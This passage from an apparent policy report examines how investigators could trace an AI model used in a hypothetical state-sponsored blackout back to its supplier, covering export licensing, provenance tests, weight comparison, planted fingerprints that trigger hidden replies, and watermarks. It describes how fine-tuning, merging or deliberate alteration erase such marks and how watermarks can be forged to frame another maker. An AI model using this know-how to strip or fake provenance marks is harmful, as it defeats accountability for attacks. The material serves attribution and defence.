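The US has also prosecuted chip smugglers. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty over a scheme to send China at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. Because the law required them to declare what they were shipping and where, they falsified the shipping papers to hide both, and the false papers helped convict them.

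Penalties can be heavy even when no smuggler is involved. Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed in February 2026 to pay $252 million, the legal maximum. Its compliance staff had used the wrong legal test to decide whether machines assembled in South Korea still counted as American.

The Remote Access Security Act would settle the question of access for cloud services generally, but it was still pending in late June 2026. The November rule has made the Act less urgent for chips. The law on models is about as uncertain as it was before the letter to Anthropic.

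### What licensing adds to accountability

Unlike the Ukrainians suing Texas Instruments, a prosecutor does not have to trace an injury to the exporter, because the duty to get a licence applies before anyone is hurt. The prosecutor has to prove only that the item went somewhere it was not allowed to go and, in a criminal case, that the exporter broke the law wilfully.

Licensing also produces a record. If State A's front firm had asked an American company for a private copy of an advanced model's weights, and those weights had needed a licence, the application would have named a recipient and a purpose. The firm would have had to lie, which is itself a crime, and State B could have begun its investigation of the blackout with the application. The June order produced a similar record on a small scale, since the annex to the second letter listed who could have Mythos 5.

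State B might never see the application, though, because American law generally keeps licensing files confidential. It would need help from the US government. The fines go to the government that imposes them, so the people who lost power would get nothing. Those people might still cite a breach as evidence of carelessness in a civil suit.

Licensing achieves very little against open weights, because the American regulations and China's draft both exempt them. Anthropic's tests found that Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese company known for publishing its models' weights, could identify the same flaws as Fable 5, so an attacker had other tools for that job while Fable 5 was offline. McGuire doubted that the administration could consistently allow an open model as capable as Mythos, given how it had treated Fable 5. Washington could try to forbid American companies to publish such a model, which would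 raise the First Amendment problem, but it could not stop a Chinese company. BIS might slow that company down by limiting its supply of chips, but that is a better argument for controlling chips than for controlling models.

Export licensing also doesn't cover stolen weights, since thieves don't apply for licences. A government can make good security a condition of exporting weights, which may prevent some thefts. Once someone has stolen the weights, the record shows only where they were last held lawfully, but that still gives investigators a short list of places to look for the leak.

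Licensing is weakest when the government that grants the licences is itself the sponsor. No export official could have stopped the CIA from supplying the contras. If State A's own companies make the model, its ministry will approve the transfer or never ask for an application. Licensing constrains a sponsor only when someone else controls what it needs, as the United States does with advanced chips and some of the best models. Even then, State A's intelligence service can download an open model, as it did in the blackout example, and no ministry will have a record of it.

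Germany's licences gave Nicaragua the dates and values it needed to argue about what German officials knew when they armed Israel. A private is-informed letter leaves outsiders with much less. The order to Anthropic became public because the company announced it and reporters obtained the letter. The administration has never fully explained why it singled out a company that was already fighting the Pentagon in court. Kessler told Congress that developers now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not take part in the government's voluntary reviews. If a government uses private letters and informal pressure to control who may use a model, victims will later struggle to find out whom the government approved, whom it refused and what it knew.

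## Model provenance tests: can a model be traced to its supplier?

If State B, the victim of the hypothetical blackout, cannot see the licensing files, its best evidence may be the militia's model itself. Researchers have built model provenance tests, which compare a suspect model with possible ancestors, known as parents. A correct result identifies the model that the militia's version came from. State B still has to work out who gave it to the militia, and its chances of doing so depend mostly on how many people had the parent.

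The choice of test depends on what investigators have recovered. If they have seized the militia's server, they can compare the weights directly. If they can only reach the model over a network, they can send it questions. After most attacks, they have only text or code that the model wrote.

### Comparing answers

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that requires only sending prompts to the suspect model and reading its replies. Fine-tuning usually changes a model fairly little, so a derived model answers much as its parent does. If State B thought the militia's model derived from a published model, P, it would proceed as follows.

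1. Draw short random pieces of text, leaving out any with an obvious next word. Almost every model would complete "To be or not to" in the same way, so that prompt is useless.
2. Send each prompt to the suspect and to P, and record the first token (a word or part of a word) that each returns.
3. Calculate the share of prompts on which the two agree.
4. Do the same with the suspect and several control models, which resemble P in purpose but are certainly not the suspect's ancestors. This shows how often unrelated models agree anyway.
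5. Check whether the suspect agrees with P more than with every control, by a wider margin than luck would explain.

The last step produces a p-value for each control, which is the probability of seeing a gap at least that large if there were no real difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the suspect agrees with P on 40 per cent of prompts and with the closest control on 30 per cent. A standard formula divides the gap by the random error one would expect from n prompts, where 0.35 is the average of the two rates:

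z = (0.40 − 0.30) ÷ √(2 × 0.35 × 0.65 ÷ n)

With 100 prompts, z is about 1.5. A gap that large would occur by chance about 7 per cent of the time, which is above the usual 5 per cent limit. With 3,000 prompts, z is about 8, and a gap that large would almost never occur by chance. When there are many controls, the test applies stricter limits to keep the overall risk of a match by chance at 5 per cent or less.

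Nikolić and colleagues tried a provenance test on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90 to 95 per cent of the parents it identified were correct (precision), and it found 80 to 90 per cent of the true relationships (recall). They got similar results with 500 prompts by choosing ones on which the candidate parents and controls tended to disagree. One-word answers to a few thousand prompts cost almost nothing on most services, but the tester must also query every candidate parent and control.

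Chance is not the main source of error, since adding prompts beyond about 1,000 lowered precision. The test began to detect fainter similarities between models that were alike but unrelated. Poor controls lowered precision much more. With only four controls picked at random, it fell below 10 per cent on the more varied of the two sets of models. State B would need controls that also know about power stations, or the test might link two unrelated models because both had learned about electricity grids. Few such controls may exist.

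The largest model in these experiments had 4 billion parameters, an eighth as many as the model used in the LAMEHUG attack. Nikolić and colleagues also assumed that nobody had altered the suspect model to hide its origin, and *Stemma* (2026), a newer test of the same general kind, relies on the same assumption. The assumption is reasonable for a company checking which of its products contain a faulty model, but a sponsor that wants to deny involvement has a strong motive to hide the model's origin.

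Picking the single best match is risky when the second best is nearly as good. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that returns a set of possible ancestor models with a statistical guarantee. A list of three candidates with a known error rate would be more useful to State B than a single name with an unknown error rate.

### Traces of the training order

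Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* that models trained independently on similar data can behave more alike than a parent model and its descendant. They therefore look for evidence of the order in which the parent saw its training examples, because an unrelated model could not share that order.

Developers normally shuffle training examples at random, and a model retains the ones it saw later slightly better because later training partly overwrites earlier training. If a suspect model descends from a particular model, it should predict that model's later examples slightly better than its earlier ones. An unrelated model should not show this pattern, even if it trained on the same texts, because it saw them in a different order. Since the shuffle was random, the developer can calculate exactly how likely a given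 correlation between training order and predictability would be by chance.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of the open models Pythia and OLMo. In all but six cases, a correlation as strong as the one they found would arise by chance at most about once in 100 million tries. But the correlations were tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needed 100,000 tokens of queries for Pythia and 5 million for OLMo. The three models with the weakest results had become much worse than their parents at predicting ordinary text. The test also suggested that the documentation for one Pythia model names the wrong training data.

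A second version of the test works on text alone, without access to the model, and there are two ways to run it. The simpler method counts phrases the text shares with the parent model's training data, and needs several hundred thousand tokens, about as much text as a few novels. In the other, the developer repeats the last part of the parent's training several times with the examples reshuffled, then checks whether the text fits the original model better than the retrained versions.

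This second method can work with a few hundred tokens. On 640 tokens from a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, the median p-value was about 0.001, but in a quarter of trials it was 0.06 or higher. The method also stopped working on small test models after fine-tuning on about 1 per cent as much data as their original training used.

The one-line commands that LAMEHUG received would be far too short for this test, though a militia that published propaganda every day might produce enough text. The developer also has to know the order of the training data and be willing to use it. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that developers who want to keep their data secret could disclose part of the order, such as that of the Wikipedia articles. In the blackout example, State B would be asking for help from a company that may be in State A.

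### Huawei and the Qwen model

Investigators who have a model's weights don't need to rely on its answers to trace it. In the best-known dispute of this kind, Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June 2025, and a few days later a group called HonestAGI claimed on the code-sharing site GitHub that Huawei had built it from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Alibaba's licence allows reuse, so the argument was mainly about credit and about Huawei's statement that it had trained the model from scratch on its own chips.

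In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) compared the two models' weights. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer has four tables of weights that control which earlier words it attends to. For each table, they measured how widely the weights were spread (their standard deviation) in every layer, plotted the results as a curve, and compared the shapes of the two models' curves. The average correlation was 0.927, where 1 is a perfect match, while most pairs of models scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

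Yoon and colleagues also checked models whose ancestry was known. Nvidia's fine-tuned version of a Llama model kept almost the same curves as its parent. So did a Qwen model that Alibaba had converted from an ordinary design into a mixture of experts, which activates only part of the model for each word. Yoon and colleagues said Huawei had made the same kind of conversion.

Other evidence came from Huawei's published code, which still contained a copyright notice naming Alibaba's Qwen team, according to zhangxinyue (2025), writing for the Chinese business site TMTPost. The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) reports that Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied on 5 July that it had built Pangu by training another company's model further. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that the lab did say the code for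 some basic components drew on open-source work. That could explain the copyright notice, because a company can reuse another's code without reusing its weights.

The correlation is harder to explain away. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) later compared methods on a standard benchmark and found that the HonestAGI method was right 99.6 per cent of the time, which is a good reason to take the accusation seriously. But a correlation of 0.927 does not mean a 93 per cent probability of copying, and Yoon and colleagues did not calculate how likely it was to arise by chance. Some pairs within the Qwen family reached about 0.9, so high scores also occur among models that merely share a developer.

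The dispute ended without an accepted answer, even though both companies had published their models and no one had died. The analysis disappeared from GitHub, although The Decoder found an archived copy. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) notes that no neutral party could rerun the analysis. State B would be making a far graver accusation, perhaps as the only party holding the militia's server.

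Bin Adil and Aamir built a public tool partly in response. It samples 100 to 300 megabytes of a model that might take up 15 gigabytes, and compares the sample with 37 well-known base models. On models with documented ancestry, it identified the parent in all 13 cases and made no false match in 107 comparisons with unrelated models. They designed it to give no verdict when the evidence is weak, because they regard a false accusation as the worst mistake it could make. It can also estimate how much each source model contributed to a merged model, provided it has the source models to compare.

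No existing register would trace a model to its supplier. More than 60 per cent of the models on Hugging Face have no documented parent. Comparing weights cannot detect distillation, because a model trained on another model's answers does not inherit its weights.

*One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports two cases that show the limits of tests that use only a model's answers. Answers from Palmyra X5, which Writer sells as its own model, were statistically indistinguishable from those of an open Qwen model. This does not show what Writer intended, and there may be an innocent explanation. An Nvidia model known to derive from Llama looked closer to Qwen models than to any Llama model, because heavy further training had overwritten the traces of its ancestry. An investigator who trusted that result would have looked for the wrong supplier.

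Private information in a model can be better evidence of its origin than a general resemblance to another model. In 2024, a team promoting a model called Llama3-V was found to have copied much of it from another model, MiniCPM. Zhang and Goldstein explain that part of the evidence came from testing it on rare inscriptions on ancient Chinese oracle bones, which few other models would have been able to read. State B could test the militia's model in a similar way. If the model could reproduce the layout of a substation from drawings that only State A's intelligence service had stolen, that would point directly to State A, whichever base model the militia had used.

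### Marks that a maker adds

A maker can also mark a model before releasing it. A planted fingerprint is a hidden behavior, such as a preset reply to a secret question, which the maker can later test for in a suspect model. A watermark is a slight statistical bias in the model's word choices, which a detector can find in the text. The maker of an open model has to build the watermark into the weights, because users run the model with their own software and could leave out a separate watermarking step.

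The best fingerprinting results in 2026 are good. In *The Shape of Ownership*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to arrange their concluding sentences according to secret patterns of meaning, but only when answering questions on one subject, such as mathematics. To check a suspect model, the owner asks it 100 ordinary mathematics questions and declares a match if more than 22 of the conclusions fit the patterns.

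The method detected the fingerprint in all 57 combinations of model and test condition, which included compressing the model and rewording its answers, and never in an unmarked model. The fingerprint also survived further training on each of four datasets. A new model distilled from a marked one inherited the fingerprint even when only 5 per cent of its training questions were about mathematics, so this method can detect distillation that weight comparison misses.

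Older fingerprints did worse. Chain & Hash survived two of Sun and colleagues' four rounds of further training, while *KinGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning erased it. This suggests that survival depends on the model and the training data, so a maker can't assume that a fingerprint that lasted in one experiment will last elsewhere. Sun and colleagues used models of up to 7 billion parameters and assumed that the other side did not know the secret patterns, which leaves open whether the fingerprint would withstand somebody who had worked them out.

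Watermarks in weights are more fragile. *OpenStamp* (2026) describes one that makes a small fixed change to the last part of the model. Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard (2026), in *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification*, tested it on two models. After compression or the removal of some weights, detectors still caught 85.6 to 94.8 per cent of marked passages. After a short round of further training, they caught 28.8 per cent for one model and 11.6 per cent for the other. The passages were 64 tokens long, and longer ones would give a detector more evidence.

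*Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar fall in detection with another watermark, from about 98 per cent to between 15 and 40 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. Detection was worst on the subject of the new training. Merging a marked model with others also weakens the mark. Scharff and colleagues simulated merges while training their watermark, which raised detection after one common kind of merge by 25 percentage points on average.

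State B can infer very little from a missing mark, because honest users fine-tune and merge models every day, and anyone who holds the weights can weaken a mark by accident or on purpose. Finding a mark is much stronger evidence, although researchers have shown that outsiders can sometimes imitate a text watermark and so put the blame on the wrong maker.

Few makers seem to use these provenance methods. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open language models of 2025, including Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, and found no mention of them. A maker could be using them without saying so. But even a mark that survived any changes to the model would be the same in every public copy. It could show that a militia used Qwen, for example, but not who supplied it.

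### How far a match should move suspicion

Bayes' rule makes this point precise. It multiplies the starting probability of each explanation by the chance of seeing the new evidence if that explanation is true, then rescales the results to add up to one. All numbers in the following example are invented.

Before examining the model, State B thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that State A sponsored the militia, 20 per cent that State C did, 10 per cent that State D did and 30 per cent that nobody did. Its investigators then identify the model, and the table shows three possible results. The first number in each cell is the chance of finding that model if the explanation in that row is true, and the second is the updated probability of that explanation.

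| Who sponsored the militia? | Before the test | A popular open model | An unreleased model that only A, C and its maker hold | A fine-tuned model that A has used before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 40% | 0.30 → 39% | 0.20 → 66% | 0.10 → 99% |
| State C | 20% | 0.30 → 19% | 0.20 → 33% | 0.001 → under 1% |
| State D | 10% | 0.25 → 8% | 0.002 → under 1% | 0.001 → under 1% |
| Nobody | 30% | 0.35 → 34% | 0.002 → under 1% | 0.001 → under 1% |

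For the popular open model, State A's figure is 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12. The four rows add up to 0.31, and 0.12 ÷ 0.31 is about 39 per cent. State B learns almost nothing from the match, because every sponsor could have chosen that model and so could a militia acting alone. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month, according to Casper and colleagues. If anything, the match slightly favours the explanation that the militia had no sponsor, since a group without help would have little choice but to use a public model.

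If the model is unreleased, State D and a lone militia could have got the weights only by theft or a leak, so they become very unlikely suspects. State A's probability rises to 66 per cent, but it is still only twice as likely as State C, as before, because both held the weights. To tell them apart, State B needs other evidence, such as the militia's known contacts.

In the last column, the militia's model matches a fine-tuned model that investigators recovered after an earlier operation they had firmly tied to State A's intelligence service. Few others could have had that version, so the probability rises to 99 per cent.

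That figure holds only if the test never makes a false match. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool made none in 107 comparisons, but a tool that wrongly matched nearly 3 per cent of unrelated models would still have about a one in twenty chance of the same result. If the false-match rate were 3 per cent, State A's 99 per cent would fall to about 73. A match from a second test that worked differently and made independent errors would raise it to about 97.

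State C might also have stolen State A's model and given it to the militia to frame State A. If the chance of finding State A's model with a militia sponsored by State C were 2 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, the probability that State A was the sponsor would fall from 99 to about 90 per cent, even with a perfect test. A probability of 73 or 90 per cent falls well short of the "fully conclusive" evidence that the International Court of Justice required before it would hold Serbia responsible for genocide.

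### Why nuclear material is easier to trace

Governments have worried about secret sponsors of nuclear attacks for much longer. Nuclear forensics traces where radioactive material came from. Uranium and plutonium come in several forms, called isotopes, whose proportions reflect the reactor or enrichment plant that produced the material. Impurities can give clues to the ore and the chemical process, and products of radioactive decay show roughly when the material was last purified. Some of this evidence survives in the debris after an explosion.

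Investigators need something to compare a recovered model with. Nuclear investigators faced this problem after Libya gave up its weapons programme. American scientists reportedly concluded that some of Libya's uranium had probably come from North Korea, but they had no North Korean sample of that material. They reached this conclusion by ruling out other sources, and outside experts questioned it.

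The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (2013) that a state could not expect to remain anonymous after giving terrorists a nuclear weapon. They studied a decade of terrorist attacks and found that investigators had identified the perpetrators of 97 per cent of those that killed ten or more people in the United States or on the territory of a major ally. They argued that tracing the group to its sponsor would then be fairly easy, because few states sponsor terrorism, the groups they support usually have very few sponsors, and by their count only one sponsor, Pakistan, had nuclear weapons or enough material to make one. A state that gave terrorists a bomb would therefore have to expect retaliation.

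This argument is persuasive for a deliberate transfer, and its strength is that it relies less on laboratory analysis than on a short list of suspects. It is less reassuring about theft, because a government could claim that it had lost the weapon. Conventional attacks may also be an imperfect guide to how a nuclear one would unfold.

Part of the argument applies to AI. State B can often find out which militia attacked it and who has paid that militia for years, which accounts for the 40 per cent in the table's first column. The rest does not carry over well. Anyone with an internet connection could have supplied an open model. There may also be no supplier, because a militia can download a capable model by itself, whereas a terrorist group could hardly enrich its own uranium. A two-day blackout would also attract a much smaller investigation than a nuclear explosion.

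AI investigators also lack a sample of the model and a good reference library to compare it with. A nuclear bomb leaves radioactive debris at the scene, but an AI-assisted attack leaves commands, malware and log entries in the victim's systems while the model's weights stay on someone else's computer. Anyone can collect public models for a library, and Bin Adil and Aamir have started to, but State B would most need samples of the private models that governments and their contractors do not share.

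If investigators recover a complete copy of the model, an exact match with a file from State A's earlier operation would be stronger evidence than any chemical comparison, because two identical files of several gigabytes cannot have arisen separately. Fine-tuning the model again would destroy the exact match, and investigators would have to rely on the statistical tests.

### Evidence that would link the model to its supplier

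Investigators have often recognised hackers by their habits, such as reused code, working hours, holidays and language. Recorded Future expects AI to remove many of these clues, because the model writes the code and can run parts of the operation. But AI also leaves some clues. The security firm Group-IB found emojis in the internal messages of malware that it attributed to an Iranian group, and concluded that the operator had used AI to write some of the code. Emojis do not show who supplied the model, so State B would need other evidence.

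If the militia used a model through an API, the company's access logs can show that an account paid for by State A's front firm sent the requests that produced the attack code. For a model with restricted weights, the equivalent record is the maker's list of people approved to download them. Public downloads provide much less evidence, because a download by State A's officer looks the same as millions of others, and the militia can get its copy from someone who has already downloaded the model.

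**Per-customer marks.** A maker that sells or lends private weights to several customers could put a different fingerprint in each copy and record who received it. If the militia's model carried one of these fingerprints, State B would know whose copy it was. That customer could still claim the copy was stolen, but it would have to explain when that happened and why it had not reported the theft. The fingerprint would need to survive the militia's own fine-tuning, which Sun and colleagues' results make plausible for smaller models. Fingerprints will not help if State A made the model itself.

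Investigators who seize a server get the model's weights and can run every test described here. The server may also hold earlier versions of the model, dates and usernames in the files, and the examples used for fine-tuning, which might include State A's documents. State B would have to let neutral experts copy and examine the disks, because State A would accuse it of planting files.

**Human sources.** The people who fine-tuned the model, delivered it or taught the militia to use it are all potential sources. An engineer who defected could explain why State A built the model and who ordered the handover, which no test of the weights can establish. Intercepted calls helped in a similar way in the Flight MH17 investigation. Sources may lie for money or revenge, so investigators should check their claims against the physical evidence. If an engineer claims to have sent the militia a particular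 file on a particular day, State B can check whether the server holds that file, with the right size and date.
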